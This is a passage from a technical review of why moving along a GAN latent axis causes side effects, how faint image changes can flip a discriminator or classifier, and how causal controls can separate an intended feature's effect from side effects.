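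Correlations affect other methods too. *Interpreting the Latent Space of Generative Adversarial Networks using Supervised Learning* (2021) fits a mapping between labels and latents instead of a boundary, and when labels were highly correlated, editing one attribute again changed others.

Side effects found in one generator may not appear in another. Doubinsky and colleagues measured smaller side effects in a StyleGAN trained on the FFHQ face photographs, probably because FFHQ is larger and its attributes are less correlated. However, Shen and colleagues found that smile and gender are correlated in FFHQ, though not in CelebA-HQ. They also found that nearly all their fitted directions in StyleGAN's w space were at right angles, but long moves still changed age and glasses together. Right angles between two axes are therefore weak evidence that the features are separate.

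### Why training on images alone gives no guarantee

Even if the features in the photographs were uncorrelated, a latent could still mix them, because a GAN can work equally well with rotated codes. For example, suppose that latent z₁ controls glasses and z₂ controls brightness, and that both are independent standard Gaussians. Define two new latents:

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2  and  u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

u₁ and u₂ each have variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1, and their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0, so they are also independent standard Gaussians. A second generator could take u₁ and u₂ as input, recover z₁ = (u₁ + u₂)/√2 and z₂ = (u₁ − u₂)/√2, and draw the same image as the first. The two generators would produce the same images equally often, so they would fit even an unlimited supply of photographs equally well. But raising u₁ by 1 in the second generator raises both the glasses and brightness latents by 0.71.

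Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, prove that this problem is general. Take any two or more independent latents z with a probability density. There are then infinitely many one-to-one maps f from codes to codes for which

1. f(z) has the same distribution as z, and
2. almost everywhere, every entry of f(z) depends on every entry of z (∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ ≠ 0 for all i and j).

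The result doesn't rely on the symmetry of the Gaussian. Two uniform latents fill a square, so simply rotating them by 45° would change their distribution. But if one converts each uniform number to a Gaussian one, rotates the pair, and converts back, the codes are still uniformly distributed over the square. For example, the code (0.84, 0.50) converts to (1, 0), rotates to (0.71, 0.71), and converts back to (0.76, 0.76).

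Suppose a method trained only on images finds latents that match z perfectly. Those latents are completely mixed relative to f(z), and we can't tell from the images whether z or f(z) corresponds to the features people name. So disentanglement requires assumptions about both the model and the data.

The theorem concerns arbitrary data, but photographs of faces have particular structure. Locatello and colleagues accept that a suitable method may be able to exploit such structure in real data, and *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that some models may naturally learn the right solution. BigGAN may be an example, since its coordinates did better than random directions in Voynov and Babenko's test.

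Locatello and colleagues cite an old result that independent, non-Gaussian factors can be recovered if the data are linear combinations of them. For non-linear mixtures, independence is generally not enough, and a generator is highly non-linear. Researchers have therefore added supervision, either as labels or as knowledge of how some images are related, for instance that they are frames of the same video.

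Experiments supported the theorem's warning. Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models with six methods designed to produce disentangled latents, on seven data sets, with 50 random seeds for each setting. The seed and the settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and the researchers could not identify which models were good without labels. These models were variational autoencoders, which learn to compress and reconstruct images, so the experiments don't show how often GANs fail in the same way.

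### One latent feeds many channels

In StyleGAN2, each of the 512 numbers in w can affect every style in every layer. Some researchers use a larger space, W+, which gives each of the 18 layers its own copy of w, but one number there still affects a whole layer's styles. Wu and colleagues say this is why changing a single coordinate of w or W+ usually changes several attributes.

Their measurements support the explanation. They rated generated faces with attribute classifiers, trained further models to predict the ratings from the latents, and computed scores for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness, which is how accurately the latents predict the attributes. The maximum is 1 for all three:

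| Space | Disentanglement | Completeness | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| *First comparison* | | | |
| z | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| w | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| Styles | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| *Second comparison* | | | |
| W+ | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.94 |
| Styles | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.98 |

The two comparisons used different images, so figures from one can't be compared with figures from the other. In the first, the attributes can be predicted almost equally well from w and from the styles, so both contain much the same information, but it is distributed differently across their coordinates. *Third Time's the Charm?* (2022) found that the styles also score highest in StyleGAN3, and *LatentSwap3D* (2022) found that intermediate codes are better disentangled than input codes in generators that build faces in 3D.

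Even the styles score well below 1. Wu and colleagues looked for single channels that control each of 26 attributes and found them for 16, but not for the other ten, which include "young", "chubby" and "high cheekbones". When they compared edits of equal strength, GANSpace's lipstick direction also changed the lightness of the face, its grey-hair direction aged the rest of the face, and InterFaceGAN's grey-hair direction added wrinkles. The single style channels seemed to change only the intended attribute.

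That last finding covers only visible changes. To test whether a channel acts locally, Wu and colleagues used a low resolution, 32 × 32, and kept only the area that responded most, matched in size to the face region under test. A channel that strongly changes the hair and faintly changes the background would pass, because the faint response falls below the cut-off. Faint changes elsewhere are quite likely, since a convolution applies the same filters at every position. Strengthening a filter that draws strands of hair could also sharpen grass or knitwear.

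An edit meant to be local can also change colours elsewhere in the image. Of the 9,088 styles, 3,040 control the layers that turn feature maps into colours, and none of these had a local effect. Strong random changes to these styles altered colours but not shapes, and changes in the finest layers affected the entire image. The changes were about 15 times the channels' normal spread, so an ordinary traversal would alter colours far less. But these styles are also computed from w, so moving along a w axis to add glasses can slightly shift the colour of the whole picture.

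*Tensor Component Analysis for Interpreting The Latent Space of GANs* (Oldfield, Georgopoulos and colleagues, 2021) attributes another side effect to the way the axes are found. For a Progressive GAN, GANSpace takes the feature maps of one layer, which are indexed by channel, height and width, and flattens them into a single list of numbers. Directions found in this list can combine what the channels encode, such as colour, with how things are positioned, such as the tilt of the head. In one of the paper's comparisons, GANSpace's direction for tilting the head up and down also changed the hair colour. Oldfield and colleagues keep the three dimensions separate and look for directions in each.

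They measured the leakage by generating 100 random faces and three edited versions of each, one with different hair colour, one turned sideways and one tilted up or down. A commercial face-analysis service then estimated all three attributes in all 400 images. The average differences form a 3 × 3 matrix, with intended changes on the diagonal and off-target changes in the other six cells. After normalising the columns, the researchers average those six cells:

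off-target score = (sum of the off-diagonal entries) / (N² − N), with N = 3

Their own directions scored notably lower than those from GANSpace and two other methods, including Voynov and Babenko's. They picked each method's directions by hand and chose step sizes to make the average changes similar. The matrix records leakage among only three attributes, so a direction that also altered the background or the skin could score zero.

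### Detail that stays at the same pixels

Holding StyleGAN's noise inputs fixed removes random differences between the images of a traversal. But the noise is a grid of numbers attached to pixel positions, so when a traversal turns the head, the noise doesn't move with it.

When a face moves in StyleGAN2's images, fine detail such as skin pores tends to stay at the same pixels instead of moving with the face. *Alias-Free Generative Adversarial Networks* (Karras, Aittala and colleagues, 2021), which introduced StyleGAN3, calls this texture sticking. One demonstration averages many images made from nearly identical latent codes. If fur moved with the animal, the average would be evenly blurred, but parts of it stay sharp because individual hairs remain in place.

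A network needs position information to keep detail at fixed places in the image. Noise inputs and image borders both provide it. A subtler source is aliasing, which occurs when a pattern is too fine for the pixel grid to represent correctly. When a layer enlarges a 4 × 4 feature map to 8 × 8, imperfect filtering leaves a faint imprint of the old grid, which distinguishes odd pixels from even ones. Repeating this at every scale gives the network enough information to determine absolute positions.

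Karras and colleagues measured the problem by shifting the generator's internal starting pattern and comparing the output with a shifted copy of the original image. They report the match in decibels:

EQ-T = 10 · log₁₀(range² / mean squared difference)

On FFHQ photographs without the usual alignment, StyleGAN2 scored 15.89 dB and the translation version of StyleGAN3 scored 61.69 dB. These correspond to typical errors of about 16% and 0.08% of the full range of pixel values. (StyleGAN2 needed a slightly modified input for the test.)

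Removing only the noise inputs does not fix StyleGAN2. When Karras and colleagues did this to their modified version, the score went from 16.23 to 15.81 dB. Adding noise inputs to the finished StyleGAN3 lowered the score from 63.01 to 24.46 dB. Apparently either source of position information is enough to cause the problem, so removing one helps only if the other is removed too.

When StyleGAN3 is trained on FFHQ, the teeth in its generated faces don't move correctly as the head turns. Karras and colleagues had changed only the generator, and they suspect that the discriminator accidentally gives higher scores to images with front teeth at certain pixel positions. If so, a traversal that turns the head could lower the score by moving the teeth, and someone probing the discriminator might attribute the drop to pose.

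*Efficient Image Generation with Variadic Attention Heads* (2022) also reports faint bands in the skin of nearly every face in a curated set of StyleGAN3 samples, and nearly hexagonal patterns in one person's glasses. These observations were made by eye, in a paper about a different generator design, so they don't measure how often such patterns occur. But if an axis adds glasses with a hexagonal pattern, a discriminator could respond to the glasses, the pattern, or both.

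### Upsampling traces and high frequencies

An image can be described as a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies are gradual changes across the picture, and the highest alternate from pixel to pixel. GAN images often contain too much of the highest frequencies, though people rarely notice the excess. Schwarz, Liao and Geiger (2021), in *On the Frequency Bias of Generative Models*, trained a simple classifier on only about two numbers per image, which describe how wave strength falls off at high frequencies. It distinguished StyleGAN2 images from real photographs with 99% accuracy for faces and 92% for cats and dogs.

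Most earlier work attributed these traces to the generator's upsampling layers, which enlarge small feature maps. Schwarz and colleagues tested this without a discriminator, by training small generators to reproduce ten images exactly, with direct feedback on every pixel. Generators that filled in new pixels by interpolation produced too little high-frequency content. Those that inserted zeros between the old pixels tended to leave a checkerboard pattern, but when the loss also penalised errors in the frequencies, the later layers learned to remove it. Upsampling therefore makes the traces likely, but a generator can correct them if the training signal is good enough. Interpolation also can't explain StyleGAN2's excess high-frequency content, since it should have the opposite effect.

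They then removed the generator and used discriminators to adjust the pixels of ten images directly. The discriminators could correct high frequencies as well as low ones when the waves were strong, but did poorly when the waves were weak, as high frequencies are in natural images. The layers that shrink the image inside the discriminator also introduced artefacts into the feedback.

*Exploring The Effect of High-frequency Components in GANs Training* (2021) seems to conflict with this finding. In its examples, discriminators gave the same predictions for whole images as for their high-frequency parts alone, and the paper concludes that they use high frequencies as a shortcut. Both findings could be right, because a discriminator may rely heavily on the high-frequency differences it detects while missing weaker ones. On this evidence, both networks contribute to the problem.

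Adding a second discriminator that receives only the frequencies lowered the accuracy of Schwarz and colleagues' classifier more for dogs than for faces. For dogs, accuracy fell from 92% to 66%, but the Fréchet Inception Distance rose from 7.4 to 12.1, which means the images became less like real ones overall. For faces, accuracy fell only from 99% to 94%.

A trace that is identical throughout a traversal largely cancels out, like any shared flaw, but one that varies is a side effect. A result from Schwarz and colleagues suggests that the trace does vary. StyleGAN2's excess at the highest frequency was prominent when they averaged the images' spectra and then took the logarithm, but not when they took logarithms first. Averaging first gives more weight to images with unusually strong traces, so a minority of images may account for much of the excess. Glasses could plausibly change the trace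 too, since thin frames add sharp edges. However, these experiments compared whole collections of images and did not follow the frequencies along a traversal.

### Starting from a real photograph

Traversing a photograph first requires inversion, which means finding a latent code that reproduces the photograph approximately. *Ensembling with Deep Generative Views* (2021) found that faces in standard poses against plain backgrounds were easier to reconstruct, and that the hardest images contained text, large accessories on the head, or objects other than faces. A hat may therefore change or disappear in the reconstruction, before any latent is varied.

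Wu and colleagues compared inversion into three spaces. Searching for the styles directly gave the most accurate reconstructions, followed by W+ and then w. The order was reversed for how natural the images looked after editing. The larger spaces allow combinations of styles that did not occur in the generator's training, which helps to match an unusual photograph but tends to cause artefacts when someone edits it.

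These two kinds of error affect a probe differently. If the reconstruction has lost a hat, the hat is missing throughout the traversal, so its absence mostly cancels out as long as the comparison starts from the reconstruction and not the photograph. Artefacts that grow as the code moves do not cancel out. A more accurate reconstruction can thus make the traversal less trustworthy. As a compromise, Wu and colleagues took a first guess from a trained encoder and refined it with a 50-step search, where a full search would take a few thousand steps.

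### Image quality changes along the way

Equal steps in the latent space do not cause equal changes in the image. When Shen and colleagues moved codes along the pose axis in StyleGAN's z space, little besides pose changed near the boundary, but skin colour also changed further out. In the Progressive GAN, moving a code far enough along a gender axis produced a different person.

Image quality can also vary along an axis. Shen and colleagues labelled 4,000 flawed images from the Progressive GAN, fitted a boundary to them as they had for glasses or age, and found a direction that repaired some of the flaws. Moving along an attribute axis that overlaps with this quality axis will change how realistic the images look as well as the attribute. The overlap would be especially misleading with a discriminator, because it is trained to score realism.

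Image quality can change even when the picture changes little. In *Diamond in the rough*, Wen, Benitez-Quiroz and colleagues (2021) looked for the latent direction that changes the image least, and found that moving along it corrected many artefacts and made the images more realistic. They used relatively simple GANs, which leave more flaws to correct. Someone varying one latent at a time therefore can't assume that an axis with barely visible effects doesn't change realism.

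Deliberate attacks show how sensitive a generator can be to changes in its latent code. *On the Robustness of Quality Measures for GANs* (2022) searched for perturbations of StyleGAN2's latent codes that would push the features of the generated images away from those of real ones, and concluded that GANs are vulnerable to such attacks. These perturbations are closer to a worst case than movement along an ordinary axis, which is not chosen to do damage. The paper also shows two sets of images with similar Fréchet Inception Distances but clearly different visual quality, so a steady distance along a traversal would not prove that quality had stayed the same.

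### Which causes can a setting remove?

| Cause | Visible? | Removable by fixing a setting? |
|---|---|---|
| Correlated features in the training photographs | Often, if someone checks for age, gender and so on | No, the axis itself has to change |
| Training on images alone does not single out named features | Depends on what the latent mixes | No |
| One latent feeds many channels | Colour shifts sometimes, faint changes elsewhere rarely | No, though single style channels leak less |
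| Fresh noise for each image | Slightly, in hairs, freckles and pores | Yes, by reusing the same noise |
| Detail that stays at the same pixels | Mainly in motion | No, and switching noise off is not enough in StyleGAN2 |
| Upsampling traces and excess high frequencies | Rarely | No |
| Inversion error | Often, for hats, text and unusual objects | Yes, by starting from generated images |
| Changes in image quality | At large steps usually, at small ones not always | Partly, by keeping steps small |

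## How can a small image change flip a classifier's output?

A traversal that adds glasses may also shift the colours slightly, sharpen a texture, or move a detail by a fraction of a pixel. Such side effects are often hard to see, but they may still change a neural network's score substantially, because the effect of a change depends on its direction as well as its size. The direction is which pixel values rise and which fall, and a person can tell very little about it by looking at the image.

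### Splitting the score change in two

Write the base image x as a list of pixel values. Let a be the intended change (the glasses) and b the side effect, so that the traversal turns x into x + a + b. Let g be the gradient of the score, a list of how fast the score rises as each pixel value rises. For small changes,

L(x + a + b) − L(x) ≈ g·a + g·b

Each product is the sum, over all pixel values, of the change in that value times the score's sensitivity to it. The second term also equals ‖g‖ · ‖b‖ · cos θ, where ‖b‖ is the size of the side effect (the square root of the sum of its squares) and θ is the angle between the side effect and the gradient. How visible the side effect is depends partly on ‖b‖ but not on θ. A faint side effect that points along the gradient can therefore move the score more than adding an obvious pair of glasses, if that change is almost at right angles to the gradient.

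The approximation is rough for the glasses, because they change the image a lot and the gradient may change too. It works better for a faint change b if it uses the gradient at the image with glasses, x + a. Because that gradient may differ from the one at x, the same slight brightening can change the classifier's output on faces with glasses but not on faces without them.

### The arithmetic for one image

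A colour image of 256 × 256 pixels has 196,608 values. With values from 0 to 1, the smallest step in an ordinary 8-bit image is 1/255, which nobody would notice. Suppose that a linear scorer multiplies each value by a weight of either +0.001 or −0.001 and adds up the products. Now change every value by one step, up or down:

| Signs of the changes | Calculation | Score change |
|---|---|---|
| All match the weights | 196,608 × 0.001 / 255 | 0.77 |
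| 51% match | (0.51 − 0.49) × 0.77 | 0.015 |
| Random | √196,608 × 0.001 / 255 | typically 0.0017 |

With random signs, the upward and downward pushes nearly cancel. A sum of n random +1s and −1s typically has a size of about √n, which is 443 here, so the aligned change moves the score 443 times as far as a random change of the same size. To reach 0.77 with random signs, each value would have to change by about 1.7, which is more than the difference between black and white. If just 51% of the signs are right, the score moves about nine times as far as it typically does with random signs.

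For comparison, suppose that glasses change 3,000 of the values by 0.3 each, and 60% of the changes match the weights in sign. The glasses then raise the score by 3,000 × 0.3 × 0.001 × 0.2 = 0.18. A one-step side effect across the whole image would raise it by 0.23 if 65% of its signs matched. The side effect would then account for more than half of the total increase, even though a viewer would notice only the glasses.

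Whether the output flips also depends on the image's starting score. If base images had scores spread evenly between −5 and 5, the fully aligned change would turn about one image in 13 from "fake" to "real", while a random change would flip about one in 7,000.

### Changes chosen to fool a network

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" for inputs altered slightly to make a network answer wrongly. For each image, they searched for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong label while keeping all pixel values in the permitted range. For AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, the changes averaged 0.0065 per pixel value over 64 images, or about 1.7 steps on the 0 to 255 scale. AlexNet labelled every altered image shown in the paper "ostrich".

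Their experiments on MNIST digits show that the direction of a change can matter more than its size. In a small network with two hidden layers, changes averaging 0.058 per pixel made it misclassify every training image. Random Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, nearly twice as large, caused no errors, and noise of 0.3 caused errors on only 5% of images.

An altered digit that fooled one network sometimes fooled another. Images made for a network with 200 units in each hidden layer caused 20.3% errors in a network with 100, and images made for the smaller network caused 6.6% errors in the larger one. Random noise of 0.1 caused no errors in either. So a change aligned with one network's gradient was partly aligned with the other's, though usually not enough to flip the other network's answer. Szegedy and colleagues found that adversarial examples also transferred between networks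 trained on separate halves of the data, which is hard to explain if they depend only on accidents of one training run.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained the effect with the arithmetic used above. If an input has n values, the weights have average size m, and each value may change by ε, then the output can change by εmn. This grows with the number of values even though no single change gets any larger. They argued that deep networks behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen, and they tested this with a simple attack:

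change = ε · sign(gradient of the loss with respect to the image)

In one example, changing each pixel value by no more than the smallest step of an 8-bit image was enough to change the label given by GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier.

The cleanest test used a linear classifier that distinguishes 3s from 7s, because the formula is exact for linear classifiers. Changing each pixel by 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. The change is visible, but people can still read the digits. Goodfellow and colleagues also trained a network on digits with random noise of up to the same size, and it still misclassified between 86% and 90% of adversarial examples. A similar network trained on adversarial examples misclassified 17.9%. Training on random noise helps little because the noise's average dot product with any gradient is zero, so the training images rarely change in the direction that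 causes the errors.

### Predictive patterns that people do not see

The linear argument explains why a small change aligned with the gradient can matter, but not what the gradient represents. It might reflect useless quirks of the network, or patterns in images that help with classification. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* by Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) examines the second possibility.

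In their terms, a feature is any number f(x) computed from an image x. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is above zero. It is robust if this average stays above zero even when an attacker makes the worst permitted small change to each image. A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it rewards both kinds.

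To find out whether non-robust features are useful by themselves, they built a training set that looks entirely mislabelled:

1. Take a training image, such as a dog, and pick another class, such as cat.
2. Alter the image slightly so that an ordinary classifier calls it a cat. To a person it is still a dog.
3. Label the altered image "cat".
4. Train a new classifier on these images alone, and test it on unaltered images with correct labels.

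The alterations seem to carry meaning, because the new classifier learned something from them that helps with ordinary photographs. When the researchers picked the wrong classes at random, it classified 63.3% of test images correctly on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and 87.9% on a reduced version of ImageNet. The same training on the original images gave 95.3% and 96.6%.

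In a second, more convincing version of the experiment, the wrong label depended on the true one, so that all dogs might be labelled "cats". A classifier that learned the visible shapes would then get ordinary photographs wrong. The new classifiers still reached 43.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the reduced ImageNet, so they had learned a good deal from patterns that people do not notice.

This does not show that all adversarial examples work this way. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge other causes and mention that another researcher constructed perturbations from which a new classifier cannot learn. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls examples of this second type "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots in a particular set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that if non-robust features were as useful as ordinary ones, a network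 should be able to learn good general representations from them alone, and it disputes that they are useful in this sense.

The high-frequency traces that Schwarz and colleagues measured are an obvious source of features that a discriminator can use but people can't see. If adding glasses slightly changes those traces, a discriminator that responds to the change is using real evidence about where the image came from. The response would still confound a measurement of the effect of glasses. It would probably recur in other discriminators trained against the same generator, whereas a response due to a blind spot might disappear at the next checkpoint.

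### Small changes that nobody searched for

Adversarial examples come from a search, and a traversal does not search for a flip. A closer comparison is Azulay and Weiss's *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018), where the researchers chose the changes in advance. They took 1,000 random ImageNet images and six trained networks, and made pairs of images that differed by one pixel in position or size. They did this in four ways:

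1. Crop a random square from the photograph, then move the crop by one pixel diagonally.
2. Shrink the photograph, place it on a black background, and move it by one pixel.
3. Do the same, but fill the background with colours blended from the photograph.
4. Shrink the photograph onto a black background and change its size by one pixel.

People could not see the difference between the two images in a pair, yet for some combinations of network and method, the network's top label changed in nearly 30% of cases. Cropping, which resembles how such networks are trained, had a smaller effect. It changed the top label in 5% to 14% of cases and the probability of the original label by about 0.03 to 0.06 on average. So a label change did not always mean that two labels had been almost tied in probability.

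Azulay and Weiss trace the problem partly to downsampling, in which a layer keeps only some positions of a feature map. Suppose a unit responds only when an eye is exactly in the centre of its field, and the next layer keeps only the even positions. If the eye moves from an even pixel to an odd one, the response is lost. One of the networks they tested reduces the image by a factor of 60 in each direction, so only one shift in 3,600 is sure to leave the output unchanged. Training on shifted copies helps mainly with images that resemble the training set.

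These results are consistent with the finding that random noise is mostly harmless, because a one-pixel shift, though small to the eye, changes the pixels along a sharp edge by a large amount and in a coordinated way. A traversal may cause a similar shift if, for example, an axis for glasses also moves the face a little. Discriminators such as StyleGAN2's also downsample, so they could plausibly be sensitive to such movement. The ImageNet results can't be used to estimate how often a discriminator's output would flip, though, because a classifier with a thousand labels has many that score close to the top one, while a discriminator has only one threshold.

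### Are recent vision models more stable?

Many newer classifiers are vision transformers, which split an image into patches and compute how the patches relate. In *Alias-Free ViT*, Michaeli and Soudry (2025) tested one such model, XCiT-Small, by shifting images so that pixels leaving one side re-entered on the other. The model classified 82.0% of ImageNet's test images correctly, and its prediction stayed the same after 91.4% of random whole-pixel shifts. Its accuracy fell to 70.9% when an image counted as correct only if the model classified all 169 versions correctly, covering every shift of up to six pixels in each direction. A smaller model's accuracy fell from 70.4% to 50.9%.

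They then redesigned the network so that shifts would not produce aliasing. The redesigned XCiT-Small gave the same answer after 99.5% of random shifts, and its accuracy under the worst shift was 81.3%, almost the same as its ordinary accuracy of 81.8%. Sensitivity to small shifts is therefore largely a matter of design, but removing it increased training time from 69 hours to 487. Stability under shifts also doesn't imply stability under the worst change of individual pixel values. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) continues the theoretical study of vulnerability to such pixel changes.

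Training on adversarial examples can bring a network's sensitivities closer to those of people. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an online essay, describes an experiment in which Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo looked for image changes of total size 30 that would alter the answers of networks trained this way. On images of 224 × 224 pixels, that is an average of about 20 steps out of 255 per value. Two ImageNet photographs typically differ by about 130. The changes also altered what people reported seeing when they looked at the images for up to 0.8 seconds, while random changes of the same size had no effect. This suggests that direction matters more than size for human vision too. After ordinary training, the directions that change a network's answer are often ones that people do not notice.

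### Do a generator's side effects line up with the gradient?

A prober can ignore most faint side effects if they behave like random noise, but even invisible ones could dominate the result if they tend to point along the discriminator's gradient. There is reason to suspect that they do, because a GAN's generator learns entirely from that gradient. *Rob-GAN* (2018) argues that a generator could exploit a fragile discriminator much as an attacker does, and that once the discriminator learns to recognise one adversarial pattern, the generator will easily find another.

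This is an argument rather than a measured result, though it has some experimental support, since a collapse followed when Brock and colleagues froze BigGAN's discriminator. But the changes that raised the score in that experiment were drastic, so it is weak evidence about faint ones.

Faint patterns appear in images generated by CycleGAN, a system that learns to translate between two kinds of image. In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. One generator turns a photograph into a map, and a second turns the map back into a photograph. Part of the loss penalises differences between the original photograph and the reconstruction.

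The reconstructions were suspiciously accurate. In one, black dots on a white roof reappeared exactly, although the map showed that area as plain grey. Increasing the local contrast revealed a fine pattern in parts of the map that looked empty. When Chu and colleagues added random noise of about 3 steps out of 256, the reconstruction changed almost as much as it would with any amount of noise. Saving the map as a JPEG destroyed the reconstruction, but smooth noise, which varies slowly across the image, had little effect. The first generator had therefore stored most of the information about the photograph in a faint high-frequency signal.

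The CycleGAN result measures what a generator can learn to do, but the second network in CycleGAN is another generator, and the loss rewards both for cooperating. The second generator became more sensitive to faint signals as training went on. In an ordinary GAN, the discriminator trains against the generator, so StylEx is closer to CycleGAN in this respect than an ordinary GAN is.

An ordinary GAN's loss also doesn't reward the generator for making the score vary along an axis. There is even a reason for such effects to average out. In many generators, the first layer multiplies the latent code by weights and adds an adjustable offset, so moving every code one step along an axis has the same effect as changing the offset. If such a move lowered the generator's loss, training could make the improvement permanent by adjusting the offset. A generator that can't improve further against its current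 discriminator would therefore have an average score slope of zero along every axis, with each image weighted as it is in the loss. Individual faces could still have steep slopes in opposite directions.

Real training does not settle at that point, because the discriminator keeps changing. This also weakens the case for alignment, since a pattern that exploited an earlier discriminator may not match the current one's gradient. But the generator keeps following the new gradient, and the transfer experiments showed that two networks' gradients can partly agree. How much alignment survives from one update to the next has to be measured.

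Many GANs also limit how steep the discriminator can be. A discriminator is K-Lipschitz if

|L(x) − L(y)| ≤ K · ‖x − y‖

for every pair of images x and y. Spectral normalisation, which rescales the weights of each layer, aims for K = 1, while gradient penalties add a term to the loss that discourages steep or unusual slopes. These methods make extreme sensitivity less likely, but even K = 1 leaves considerable room. Changing every value of a 256 × 256 image by one step out of 255 gives a distance of √196,608 / 255, or 1.74, so the score may still move by up to 1.74. The linear scorer in the example already meets the limit, with a K of 0.44. Some penalties also apply only at real photographs, or at blends of real and generated images, and a traversal consists of neither.

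Measurements show that random noise rarely flips a classifier's output, which is the best evidence against worrying about every faint side effect. But this evidence applies only to side effects that resemble random noise, and many do not. A slight brightening, for example, raises every pixel value. In the linear example, if 51% of the weights were positive, brightening every value by one step would raise the score by 0.015, about nine times the effect of changing each value by one step in a random direction. Grissom and colleagues found that StyleGAN3's discriminator gave brighter and redder photographs higher scores, so a slight shift in colour could well affect its output. A side effect can change the score without being an adversarial pattern if it alters a feature that the discriminator uses.

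The most direct evidence about discriminators comes from Li, Xia and colleagues (2020), in *A New Perspective on Stabilizing GANs training*. They looked for pairs of generated images, G(z) and G(ẑ), within a distance of 0.1 of each other, where the discriminator classifies one as real and the other as fake. For several GANs trained on CIFAR-10, they report that the share of generated images with such a neighbour was considerable and fluctuated during training. Both images in each pair come from the generator, so a small movement in the latent space can flip a discriminator's output without anyone editing the pixels directly.

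People might still see the difference between the two images, depending on what the 0.1 measures. If it is a limit on each pixel value, a value could change by 25 steps out of 255, which people could see. If it is the total distance across a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values, the average change would be less than half a step. In a separate test, Li and colleagues changed the pixels directly. The outputs of ordinary discriminators flipped after an average of three or four small gradient steps, and the researchers could see no difference in the images.

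One remedy, direct adversarial training, changes each image before the discriminator is trained on it, using one gradient step that moves the discriminator's output towards its average for the other class. For images that the discriminator already classifies well, this acts approximately as a penalty on the squared slope of its output. The method greatly reduced the share of generated images that had a nearby image classified the opposite way, which suggests that much of the problem came from how steeply the discriminators' outputs changed.

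Varying one latent moves the image along only one axis, but a nearby image that the discriminator classifies differently may lie in any latent direction. Suppose a generator has 512 latents, each of which changes the image by the same amount in a different direction, and these directions are random relative to the gradient of the discriminator's score. For the same size of image change, the best combination of all 512 would then move the score about √512, or 23, times as far as a typical single latent. Flips should therefore be much rarer along a single latent's axis than near-identical pairs with opposite classifications might suggest, unless the unintended changes along that axis happen to involve something the discriminator uses.

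## How can the effect of the intended feature be separated from that of side effects?

An ideal test of whether the discriminator responds to glasses compares two images that differ in glasses and in nothing else that affects its score. Researchers don't know in advance which other differences affect the score, so they combine several imperfect controls that fail in different ways.

### An invented case

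Suppose that a discriminator's score is

L = −0.3 + 4b

where b is how much brighter an image is, on average, than the base image, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Glasses play no part in the score. The generator has an axis that people call "glasses", and one step along it adds glasses but also raises b by 0.1.

| Image | b | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base image | 0 | −0.3 | Fake |
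| One step along the "glasses" axis | 0.1 | +0.1 | Real |
| Base image with only the glasses pasted in | 0 | −0.3 | Fake |
| Base image brightened by 0.1, without glasses | 0.1 | +0.1 | Real |

The traversal looks convincing, because glasses appear and the verdict flips. The two controls in the last rows show that brightness caused the flip.

Either control could mislead if used alone. Suppose that the score were −0.3 + 4bg, where b is the added brightness and g is 1 for a face with glasses and 0 for a face without. Pasting in the glasses would leave the score at −0.3, and so would brightening the image, yet the full step along the axis would raise it to +0.1. A third image with both changes would also score +0.1, which would show that the two act together. If it scored −0.3 instead, moving along the axis would have to be changing something else that affects the score.

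### Confounders and ambiguous manipulations

In causal inference, a confounder is a common cause of two things that makes them vary together. In a collection of photographs, age is a confounder if older people wear glasses more often and also have wrinkles that affect the score. Glasses and the score would then be correlated even if the network ignored glasses.

A traversal has no confounder in this strict sense, because the experimenter sets the latent and nothing else influences it. Random assignment, the standard remedy for confounding, doesn't help here because the same step in the latent changes both the intended feature and brightness.

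Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, analyse this problem with an invented medical example. Researchers want to know how total cholesterol affects heart disease, but total cholesterol is the sum of two kinds, HDL and LDL. HDL protects against heart disease and LDL promotes it:

| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Chance of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 40% |
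| High | Low | Medium | 10% |
| Low | High | Medium | 80% |
| High | High | High | 30% |

With the frequencies Spirtes and Scheines assume for each kind of cholesterol, 48% of the population has heart disease. A drug that sets total cholesterol to "medium" could cut this to 10% or raise it to 80%, depending on which kind it changes. They call such a manipulation ambiguous. They point out that a randomised trial of one drug would give a single, precise answer, and nothing in the data would show that another drug could have the opposite effect.

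The instruction "add glasses" is ambiguous. Many different images would count as the same face with glasses, including brighter and darker ones, and each generator's axis produces one of them. If an axis also brightens the image, averaging the results over a thousand random faces won't remove the effect of the brightening, just as giving a drug to a thousand patients won't remove its side effects.

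The ambiguity is sometimes harmless. In a second version of the example, both ways of reaching a medium total give a 30% chance of heart disease, so the effect of setting the total to "medium" is well defined. Similarly, it doesn't matter how an axis changes brightness if the discriminator ignores brightness. When the effect depends on the method, Spirtes and Scheines consider it most informative to report the whole range of possible effects. For a discriminator, this could mean reporting the effects measured along several glasses axes.

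### What counts as a visual cause?

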